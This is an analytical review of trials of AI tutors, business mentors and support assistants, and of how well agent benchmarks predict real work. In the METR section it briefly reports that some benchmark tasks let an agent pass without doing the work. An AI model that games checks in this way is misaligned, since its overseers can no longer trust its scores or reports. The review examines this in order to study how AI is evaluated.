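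Two of the 14 trials fit that description. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied 759 secondary students. The AI group practised English with Microsoft's Copilot in after-school sessions for six weeks, guided by teachers. They scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than students without the sessions, and 0.21 higher in the school's regular exam. Some of the gain may have come from the extra hours with a teacher, which the comparison group did not get.

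The trial in Sierra Leone partly avoids this problem because it took place during normal lessons. Google's LearnLM Team (2026) randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes to carry on as usual or to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks, the classes with AI were 0.26 standard deviations ahead. The analysis covers 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8.

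*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly in England. Medly sets practice questions for GCSE science (the national exams that most students take at 16) and marks the written answers. Students had already studied the topics in class. For four weeks, half of them did a Medly activity of about 30 minutes a week, while the others spent the same time revising the topic however else they liked. Some of the second group used other learning software, so to show a benefit, Medly had to be better than what students already had.

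The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the comparison group 11.39, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. However, 929 students took the first test and 644 took the last. More students dropped out of the comparison group (33%) than out of the Medly group (28%), so the groups may no longer have been comparable. AI also marked the final test, though class teachers checked its marks.

Most of these trials lasted hours or weeks. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) followed 7,200 students for whole terms between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The 55 classes were mainly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own tools with technical help from the researchers. These included coaches that answer a question with another question, simulated clients for students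 to interview, and tutors that set extra exam practice.

The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their tools immediately or wait a term. They compared each class's results on in-person exams, taken without AI, with those of earlier years. Students in the classes with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Neither student satisfaction nor engagement changed measurably. The researchers measured engagement with whatever records each class had, such as attendance or completed homework.

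Li and colleagues attribute the gain to letting instructors design the tools. This is plausible because instructors know where their students usually get stuck, but the trial did not include a comparison class that used an ordinary chatbot. Students at Middlebury also gained from using unmodified ChatGPT, which suggests that custom design may not always be necessary. The trial used the courses' own exams, so instructors could build practice tools around the kinds of questions they would later set. This may produce larger gains than an outside exam would show.

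The largest effect comes from one of the shortest trials. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 194 physics undergraduates at Harvard over two weeks. Each student learned one of two topics from an AI tutor and the other in class. The class was a demanding comparison because experienced instructors had students solve problems in groups and gave them feedback, which usually works better than a lecture. The median student still learned more than twice as much from the AI, in less time. They estimate the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations.

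The AI tutor relied heavily on work the instructors had done in advance. KQED reports that students did the same activities with both kinds of teaching, and that Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class. He also said he did not mean that AI should replace professors. Students took the tests right after each lesson, so the trial cannot show whether the advantage lasted until the final exam.

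### AI that works through human tutors

AI can also help a tutor instead of teaching the student directly. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested one such system, *Tutor CoPilot*, with 900 tutors who taught maths by online chat to 1,800 school students in the United States. Most of the students came from communities with poor access to good teaching. When a student made a mistake, a tutor with Tutor CoPilot could ask for suggested replies, then send one, edit it or ignore it.

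Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. The gain was largest, at 9 points, for students of the lowest-rated tutors. Newer programmers likewise gained most from Copilot in the trials at Microsoft and other companies. Tutors who had the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, so it seems to have helped them do some of what good tutors already do. It cost only about $20 per tutor a year. Some tutors complained that its suggestions did not suit the student's age.

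*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The students used Eedi's maths platform for an hour a week over seven weeks. When they got a question wrong, the platform gave 91 of them a hint that Eedi had written in advance and sent the other 74 to a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether the human tutor wrote the messages alone or LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for teaching, drafted them.

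Human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted before the student saw it, and they changed or rewrote 926 of the 3,617 drafts (26%). Many changes were tiny, such as deleting an emoji, but about 44% of all changes adjusted the pace of the conversation so that students would not lose patience. LearnLM tended to keep asking students to explain their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. The drafts contained five factual errors and nothing harmful.

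The researchers then looked at whether students got the first question of the next topic right without help.

| Help on the previous topic | Correct on the next topic |
|---|---|
| Hint written in advance | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human tutor checking every message | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors alone is uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. On simpler tasks, such as correcting the original mistake, both kinds of tutoring did about equally well and much better than hints. These results support the view that a tutor with AI is at least roughly as good as a tutor without it, but they cannot show how LearnLM would have done without a human tutor.

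The 74% approval rate is for individual messages, and a conversation contains many. If tutors' changes fell at random, only about 5% of conversations with ten drafts would have needed none. The real share is probably higher, because the changes would have been concentrated among certain students and topics. Even so, the AI drafted only one message at a time for a tutor to review, which is the least autonomy an agent can have.

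### What happens when nobody is watching

Trials usually give students time, a working tool and a reason to use it properly. Many students at Middlebury used ChatGPT as a tutor, but they had proctors in the room, could win money for better test scores, and had little else to do. Both groups spent about 33 of their 35 minutes working. Contractor and Reyes warn that in ordinary coursework many students probably use AI to finish sooner, and may learn less overall even if they learn more per minute of study.

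A Chinese study they cite has similar results. Secondary students who used AI did worse in exams, but the drop was mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as classmates without it scored about the same as those classmates.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studies this on a larger scale, using millions of records from a commercial maths platform covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Because the researchers could not assign AI at random, they compared problems that AI can solve more or less easily, and supervised work with unsupervised work. If students spend less time mainly on problems a chatbot can answer, and mainly when unsupervised, AI is the most likely cause. The researchers concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. One of them,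 Rismanchian, told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

Students may also make little use of a tool that would help them. Of the 25 instructors who introduced AI in the trial by Li and colleagues, about half reported uneven use. One said that some students "used it a lot, while the rest used it once", and a few noticed that use was tied to particular tasks, for example rising before deadlines. The average gain of 0.32 includes the students who barely used the tools, which is encouraging, though these instructors had volunteered for a trial and kept improving what they had built.

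In the Medly trial, each extra question a student answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. Harrison and colleagues caution that keen students answer more questions and would probably have done well anyway. Only six of the 39 groups of classes returned a survey about how they had used Medly. The most obvious problem they described was that students had trouble logging in, especially on phones.

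*The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), by Laurence Holt, examined studies of popular maths practice programs that predate generative AI. Their makers reported good results for students who used the programs as recommended, but only about 5% of students did. A chatbot may hold students' attention better than a page of exercises, but none of the AI tutor trials discussed here gives a comparable figure for ordinary use.

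Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations for students who use it as intended, does nothing for those who barely open it, and lowers scores by 0.19 for those who copy its answers, as plain GPT-4 did in Turkey. If 40% of students use it well and 20% copy, the average gain is 0.08. If 20% use it well and 40% copy, the average falls by about 0.02. A school that bought the tutor after reading about a gain of 0.3 could therefore see a much smaller gain, or even a slight loss, even if the trial was sound.

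### How much of the evidence concerns AI alone

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study by Handshake AI, part of a careers platform for students, is the best test of AI tutoring without a human teacher. In summer 2026, researchers gave 2,383 people an hour of teaching for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Some students had a human tutor by video call, others chatted by text with one of 13 AI models, and a control group watched unrelated videos. The AI received two general prompts and the student's mistakes on a first test. It then planned the lesson, wrote practice problems and taught, without anyone checking its messages.

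On a second test, students with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than the control group, or between one and two extra questions out of 27. Human tutors were ahead of the AI by 0.6 points, a difference small enough that the researchers call the two equivalent. They found this equivalence on the full exam and on its math section, but the verbal results were too uncertain to establish it. The whole comparison also depends on few tutors, since many students shared the same one.

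The cheapest model cost about 7 cents per session, while an hour with a human GRE tutor typically costs $75, so price would not prevent wide use. But Northcutt and colleagues invited about 70,000 students and excluded sessions in which people made little effort, rushed their answers or kept switching to other browser tabs. A human tutor would have to coax those students back to work. Students also took the second test immediately after the lesson, so some of the gain may have faded within days.

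The table compares the main trials by what people did while students used the AI. Effects are in standard deviations unless marked otherwise. The tests and comparison groups differ too much for the effects to be ranked.

| Trial | Time with AI | What people did | Compared with | Effect on unassisted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 1 hour | Nothing during the lesson | Unrelated videos | 6.2 points |
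| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Set the task and provided a short reading | Same task without AI | 0.28, then 0.21 a week later |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Practice in 4 sessions | Taught each topic first | Books and notes | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutoring prompt | Practice in 4 sessions | Taught each topic and wrote solutions for the AI | Books and notes | −0.01 |
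| Kestin and colleagues | 1 lesson | Wrote the activities and feedback | Expert teaching in class | 0.73 to 1.3 |
| Harrison and colleagues | About 2 hours over 4 weeks | Taught the topics first | Students' own revision | 0.33 |
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | 6 weeks | Guided the sessions | No extra sessions | 0.24 |
| LearnLM Team, Sierra Leone | Half of lessons for 8 weeks | Ran the lessons | Usual lessons | 0.26 |
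| Li and colleagues | A term | Designed the tools and taught the course | Same courses without the new tools | 0.32 |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | Chats over 7 weeks | Checked every message | Human tutor alone | 5.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Whenever tutors asked | Taught, with AI suggestions | Human tutor alone | 4 points |

Only the first two trials had no teacher or tutor directing the learning, and in both the AI worked with each student for an hour or less. In every longer trial, people taught the subject, led the sessions, prepared the material or checked the AI's replies. There is good evidence that AI can take over an hour of explanation and practice from a tutor. None of these trials tested whether it can take over a whole course, which would require noticing when a student stops trying a few weeks in and doing something about it.

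AI could still do a growing share of tutoring without working alone, if one tutor can supervise several chats at once. A tutor who could handle three chats instead of one would need a third of the hours to teach the same students. In the UK trial, 14 of the 17 tutors chose help with several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. The researchers could not measure how many more students each tutor could handle, because tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and writing their own messages during the same lessons. An informal simulation afterwards suggested that tutors could manage more chats with LearnLM's help. The increase depends largely on how often tutors have to step in, and in this trial they changed one draft in four.

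## Evidence from mentoring and advice

Mentoring is harder to judge than tutoring, because a tutor usually knows the right answer and can test the student at the end of the week. If the owner of a food stall asks how to earn more, a good answer depends on her rent, her savings, her neighbours' prices and how many hours she wants to work. She may see the effect on her profits only months later, mixed up with the effects of weather and school holidays. Researchers therefore need to follow many people for a long time to find out whether advice was good, and few have done this with generative AI.

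The best trials have produced conflicting results about who benefits. In customer support, AI suggestions helped the weakest staff most, while in Kenya an AI mentor seems to have helped stronger business owners and harmed weaker ones.

### A business mentor on WhatsApp

The Kenyan trial ran from May to November 2023. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The businesses included food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafes, and nine in ten made a monthly profit of about $15 to $340.

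The researchers randomly chose 322 of the owners and gave them a WhatsApp contact that connected them to GPT-4. They instructed the model to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. One owner asked how to stand out among several food stalls beside a minibus terminus. The mentor suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and a cleaner kitchen, and the owner typed "3" to hear more about the loyalty scheme.

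The other 318 owners got business training guides, which people rarely read. Because both groups received something meant to help, neither had much more reason than the other to exaggerate its results. All the owners reported their revenue and profits three times before the mentor became available and four times in the two months afterwards. The researchers combined these figures into one score.

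| Owners | Effect of the AI mentor (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |
| Stronger half before the trial | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |

The loss among weaker owners is more certain than the gain among stronger ones, because the interval for the gain includes zero. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that stronger owners "may have benefited". The researchers planned this comparison before they saw the results, so they did not find the difference by searching through many groups.

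It is unclear how many owners already had similar advice. The online appendix by Otis and colleagues reports that 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, but the researchers' article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), says 80% had never used any generative AI. If the appendix is right, many owners in the comparison group could have asked ChatGPT the same questions, which would make the mentor's effects look smaller than they were.

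### Why weaker owners did worse

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems, but they later dropped this explanation. Stronger and weaker owners sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions. The researchers also trained a program to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was in the stronger or weaker half, and it was right only 49% of the time.

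The two groups did differ in the changes they reported. Stronger owners with the mentor described changes that suited their own business. One started renting out gaming accessories in an internet cafe, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. Weaker owners with the mentor were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than weaker owners without it.

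Advice to offer a discount can be sound for one business and ruinous for another. If a shop buys an item for 50 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount cuts the profit on each item from 50 shillings to 40, so the shop must sell 25% more to earn the same total profit. If the item costs the shop 80 shillings, the same discount halves the profit on each item, and the shop must sell twice as many.

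The researchers conclude that on broad problems AI "amplifies the role of human judgment". This is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's judgement or trace any owner's losses to a particular discount. Figures in their appendix also complicate this explanation. Without AI, 55% of stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of weaker ones. The mentor raised the weaker owners' figure to about 53%, making them more like the stronger owners in this respect, yet they earned less.

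Discounts and advertising therefore cannot be the whole problem. Weaker owners may have discounted the wrong products, had thinner margins, or run out of cash before the advertising paid off. Otis and colleagues say they do not know whether better choices would have prevented the harm, or whether it came from deeper differences in skill. They had warned owners that the mentor's advice might be wrong or unhelpful, so a warning alone was evidently not enough to protect the weaker ones.

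No other trial has yet confirmed or contradicted these results. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes the closest one, in which half of 332 entrepreneurs in Kampala get an AI mentor for a year. That year was due to end on 15 November 2026, and the trial runs until the end of 2027.

### Passing on the habits of the best staff

AI advice had nearly the opposite effect in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support staff at a large software company. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could send, edit or ignore. The company gave staff access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it.

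With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced staff, and close to zero for the most skilled and experienced. (The 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave 14% and 34%, which people still quote.) New staff also improved faster. After two months in the job, those with the assistant did as well as staff without it who had been there for more than six months.

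Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best staff. A model trained on many conversations can learn what good support workers do, even if nobody has written it down. The researchers found some direct signs of this, as less skilled staff began to write more like highly skilled ones. The gains were also largest for fairly rare problems, which come up often across a whole company but too seldom for one person to get much practice.

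During outages, when the assistant made no suggestions, support staff still did better than they had before getting it, especially if they had used it for a long time and followed its suggestions closely. They seem to have learned from it, unlike the Turkish students who did worse in exams after practising with plain GPT-4. One possible reason is that support staff see within minutes how a customer reacts to each reply, while a student who copies an answer learns only that it was correct.

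The best staff followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. If they write fewer answers of their own, future models could have fewer good examples to learn from when new problems appear.

### A randomised trial at Alibaba

A later randomized trial in China tested a similar assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 support staff at Alibaba's online marketplace Taobao, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it.

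Staff used the assistant's suggestions in only about 22% of chats. Staff with access to it identified problems 7.9% faster, and their average customer rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not change what the company allowed staff to offer. A faster and clearer reply does not help much if the customer wants a refund that company rules don't allow.

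Although the average change was small, ratings rose by 0.81 points among the fifth of staff with the lowest earlier ratings and fell by 0.28 points among the fifth with the highest.

These two figures may be too large. The weakest fifth with the assistant improved from an average of 2.18 to 2.98, a rise of 0.80. If the assistant's effect was 0.81, the weakest fifth without it did not improve at all. That would be odd, because people selected for an unusually bad month tend to do better in the next one by chance alone. Part of the reported gain could be this rebound, and part of the loss among the best staff could be a similar decline after an unusually good month. The pattern does match the earlier study, in which the least skilled gained most and the quality of the best people's work slipped.

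### Coaching for careers, job seekers and teachers

There are few trials of AI coaching from 2025 and 2026, and most don't measure whether people get better jobs or higher pay. In one of the best designed, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 people to talk to Leon, a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to answer a written questionnaire on similar topics, or to get no support. Two weeks later, people who had talked to Leon had made more progress towards their goals than those without support, by 0.33 standard deviations, but not significantly more than those who had filled in the questionnaire. Much of the benefit may therefore come from taking time to think about a goal, which people can do without AI.

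*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a second trial, in which Soh and colleagues asked people to reflect on their careers over ten days, either in conversation with GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. They ran the trial with students and then with a larger online sample. The people who talked to GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans. A questionnaire about commitment cannot show whether those plans were good, so it is unclear whether the change was harmful or useful.

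The large trials with job seekers that have reported results tested older kinds of software. Bob Emploi, a French website, gave unemployed people personalised advice on their job search. In *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues took 212,277 job seekers and encouraged a randomly chosen group of more than half to use the site. The researchers followed people's employment for 18 months and found effects that were zero or too small to distinguish from zero. They called the results "sobering" in an article for VoxEU.

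A much simpler intervention did better. *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* reports a trial in which job seekers in occupations with few vacancies received a message naming suitable alternatives. After 18 months, employment and income were 5–6% higher among unemployed people in the weakest job markets. Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) also found that personalised job recommendations tended to help people find work. Recommendations based on skills were especially useful to people with little experience whose last job had suited them badly. These trials differ too much for a firm comparison, but weaker candidates evidently can benefit from advice when it is specific and easy to act on.

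Teachers have had automated feedback on their lessons for some years. *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms* reports a randomised trial with 224 mathematics and science teachers in Utah. Software analysed recordings of lessons, and teachers who received its feedback asked better questions. But Hill, Malamut and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-enhanced coaching* that many could not find time to read it, and suggest adding a human coach.

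Hill also asked ChatGPT 5.1 to assess transcripts of three lessons that experts had already rated. It did well on the weakest lesson and worst on the best one, where it criticised the teacher for accepting different correct answers to tasks that had more than one. It also recommended step-by-step directions that would have made that lesson less demanding. Three lessons prove little, but the result resembles what happened to the best support staff. AI advice may pull everyone towards ordinary competent practice, which would help beginners but make experts worse.

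### Does advice help only people with good judgement?

If AI advice helped only people who can tell good suggestions from bad, the weakest support staff should have gained little. Ni and colleagues compared how often staff used suggestions that named the problem staff recorded at the end of the chat with how often they used suggestions that did not.

| Staff at Alibaba | Used the suggestion when it matched | Used it when it did not match |
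|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Best fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |

The best and weakest staff were both only slightly less likely to use a suggestion when it did not match the problem they recorded. The best staff were no better than the weakest at spotting mistakes, yet they lost while the weakest gained. The test is rough because a worker who accepts a wrong suggestion may also record the wrong problem, and the suggestion would then count as a match.

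The best staff seem to have lost out for a different reason. When they used the assistant, they spent more time in other customers' chats and took 9% longer to reply, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues suggest the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served these staff well.

Judgement probably matters most when an adviser's suggestions vary a lot in quality. If a business adviser's good suggestions raise profits by 5% and the bad ones lower them by 2%, an owner who acts on one suggestion gains 5% or loses 2%, depending on which one they choose.

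| Share of suggestions that are good | How the owner chooses | Average change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | Picks a good one 8 times in 10 | +3.6% |
| 3 in 10 | Picks at random | +0.1% |
| 3 in 10 | Picks a good one 1 time in 10 | −1.3% |
| 9 in 10 | Picks at random | +4.3% |

Customer support is probably close to the last row. The same questions keep coming up, and the company has set answers to many of them that new workers don't know yet. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, the economist Alex Imas similarly argues that AI narrows the gap between workers if they have a well-defined task that it does well and they use it. The Kenyan owners had a much vaguer task, and GPT-4 could not have learned from any set of past conversations which changes would pay off for a particular stall.

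People tend to act on what AI tells them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, in which researchers gave some patients access to generative AI. The decisions patients and doctors reached shifted in the direction of the AI's advice. The doctors' involvement did not cancel out the AI's influence, so the quality of its advice matters even when a professional makes the final decision.

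The Kenyan result therefore partly reflects the use of GPT-4 in 2023, with only a short prompt and whatever the owner chose to type. A better model, given the shop's costs, might offer fewer bad suggestions, so weaker owners would need less skill to choose among them. Nobody has shown this yet, but a trial with today's models could settle it within a year or so.

### Handing this work to agents

All of these tools were assistants, but customer support looks like a good candidate for agents, because the conversations are short and the suggestions already help new staff who follow them closely. Taobao's customers already talk to a chatbot first, and human staff handle the cases it can't resolve. However, the unchanged number of repeat contacts is evidence for slower uptake. An agent bound by the same refund rules would probably be quicker and more pleasant to deal with, but would leave as many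 problems unsolved unless the company let it offer customers more.

An AI mentor acting as an agent would choose among its own suggestions and carry them out, for instance by changing prices or buying advertising. This would help a weak owner only if the agent chose better than she does. In their article for managers, the Kenyan researchers mention an early test in which Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small vending business, and it sold items at a loss and gave products away. That model is far behind current ones. The researchers advise giving AI more information about each business and passing high-stakes decisions to a person. A trial in coastal Kenya, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, compares career guidance from people, from AI and from both together for about 4,000 job seekers, so it should show how much the person adds.

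Slow feedback would remain a problem even for a very capable agent. Otis and colleagues had two months of results from 640 businesses and still could not tell whether their mentor had slightly helped or slightly harmed the average owner. An agent watching one shop's sales would therefore learn very little about which of its decisions had worked. An agent that advised thousands of shops could pool their results, which no human mentor can do, and find out which kinds of shop gain from a discount. But the owners would first have to share their accounts with a service that might also be advising their competitors.

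## Whether success on test tasks carries over to real work

The case for a fast transition relies heavily on benchmarks, but so far agents do much worse on tasks that nobody designed as a test. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished, without help, a little under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. METR puts the 50% horizon of the best public models, the task length at which they succeed half the time, at up to 27 hours. Part of that gap reflects what agents cannot yet do at work, and part comes from differences in how people measured the hours. Real work can also take longer to evaluate than benchmarks, most of which score an agent within seconds. The business owners in Kenya had to wait months to see whether their AI mentor's advice had raised profits.

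### Why tests are easier than work

Suppose a manager wants last month's sales by region. In a test, the agent gets one clean file and a definition of each region, and a program checks its answer against the correct total. At work, the agent may find two conflicting files, discover that one region's boundaries changed mid-month, and have to guess whether the manager wants refunds subtracted. A colleague could settle all this in a minute if the agent knew to ask. If it guesses wrong and the report goes to the board, rerunning the task won't undo the mistake.

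METR's original tasks differ from ordinary work in much the same ways. In Transformer, Nathan Witkin, a critic of the time-horizon graph, quotes a list of differences that METR's own researchers drew up. The tasks are scored automatically, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good result would be. The agent's surroundings change only when it acts on them. It does not have to work with or against anyone else, rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and can usually recover from a single mistake.

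Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness" and compared the messier half with the tidier half. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result, since those tasks are the most like real work. The models tested were from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure can't be used to judge current ones.

Models may also have memorised some of the answers in training. Witkin checked 35 groups of METR's tasks and found that 11 had public solutions. Automatic scoring can also go wrong. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or an agent could pass without doing the work.

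Using newcomers' times may also overstate agents' abilities. Witkin points to a comparison in which METR's own engineers solved problems in METR's code 5 to 18 times as fast as the hired professionals. An agent that completes a task that takes a newcomer five hours might therefore save an experienced employee an hour or less. Witkin argues that experts' advantage would be greatest on long tasks. If so, the horizon has grown more slowly than METR's graph suggests. ErnestScribbler suspected a bias in the opposite direction, and neither had the data to settle the question.

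### Tasks that call for judgement

METR has begun to test some of what its earlier tasks left out. For its November 2026 report, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

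By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues report that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness in judgement may shrink. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

METR had seen a similar contrast within a single model. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

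Picking the wrong measure of success can matter more at work than a bug. An analyst who does this can spend three weeks on competent work that nobody can use, and the error may not show until the end.

Such tests are slow to build, and METR increasingly depends on what the companies tell it. Its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) added a few tests of its own, including a benchmark of conceptual reasoning and an open-ended research task that ends in a written report.

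### Tests built from paid work

Other researchers have built tests from paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses projects that freelancers had already completed. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that experienced professionals based on their own jobs. Mercor, a hiring platform, worked with more than 200 experts on the APEX-Agents test, which Urwin (2026) describes in *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents — for Now*.

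| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Best early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | 240 freelance projects, such as animation, game development and architecture, averaging about 29 hours | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the work in place of the freelancer's | 2.5% |
| GDPval, September 2025 | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, averaging about 7 hours | Professionals who don't know which is which rate the AI's work as good as an expert's or better | 48% |
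| APEX-Agents, early 2026 | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law tasks that require several documents and programs | The result meets criteria that experts helped to write | About 25% |

The first two scores came out within weeks of each other, but one is nearly 20 times the other. A GDPval task supplies the files and a detailed request, and the AI usually produces a single document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The freelance projects are about four times as long, and many involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, where one broken file can make the whole project useless. The standards also differ, because a flawed report can still be better than a professional's, while a client may refuse to pay for a flawed building plan.

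Scores on GDPval rose quickly. In December 2025, three months after the test's release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons. On APEX-Agents, the same model scored highest in investment banking (27.3%) and consulting (22.7%), while Gemini 3 Flash scored highest in law (25.9%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18% overall, although it had the longest time horizon METR had measured up to then, at more than five hours, so a long horizon on software tasks evidently did not guarantee success on banking or legal tasks.

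Companies have since replaced all these models several times, so the scores are better evidence of how much the choice of test matters than of what agents can do now. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two models and four other current ones on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capability.

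This is one small organisation's work, and a model can fall short of an employer's standard and still save staff a lot of time. But the models were only weeks old, so outdated technology cannot explain their failure.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Even tests built from paid work use tasks that someone selected in advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines what the company's own researchers asked agents to do. OpenAI has records of every stage of the work, and its staff know the tools unusually well, so agents should do better there than in most offices.

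A September report with the same main title explains how OpenAI produced its earlier estimates. An AI classifier examined the tasks that researchers had given to agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and calculated success rates only from those whose outcome it could establish. These tasks are probably easier for agents than the rest, which would make the success rates too high. "Researchers" here includes everyone in the research organisation, even people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

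OpenAI updated the method for its November figures. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Both are technical work inside one company, so an average for "AI research" obscures large differences between tasks, and an average for all knowledge work would obscure far larger ones.

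OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise. If researchers delegated only those two kinds of work, and monitoring made up a tenth of the requests, agents would succeed 30% of the time overall. If monitoring made up two fifths, they would succeed 47% of the time with the same model. But the September report also found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each band also got harder, the figures understate how much agents improved.

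Agents do much better when a person helps. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents finished over 70% of such tasks with some help, twice the unaided rate. Human involvement is also part of OpenAI's definition of an automated "research intern", a goal the company announced it had achieved. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

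Researchers still use agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. OpenAI notes that switching to more expensive models could explain part of the growth. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. At the busiest point of a typical day, more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once.

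In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the programmers in METR's study thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so the survey is better evidence of enthusiasm for agents than of their effect on output.

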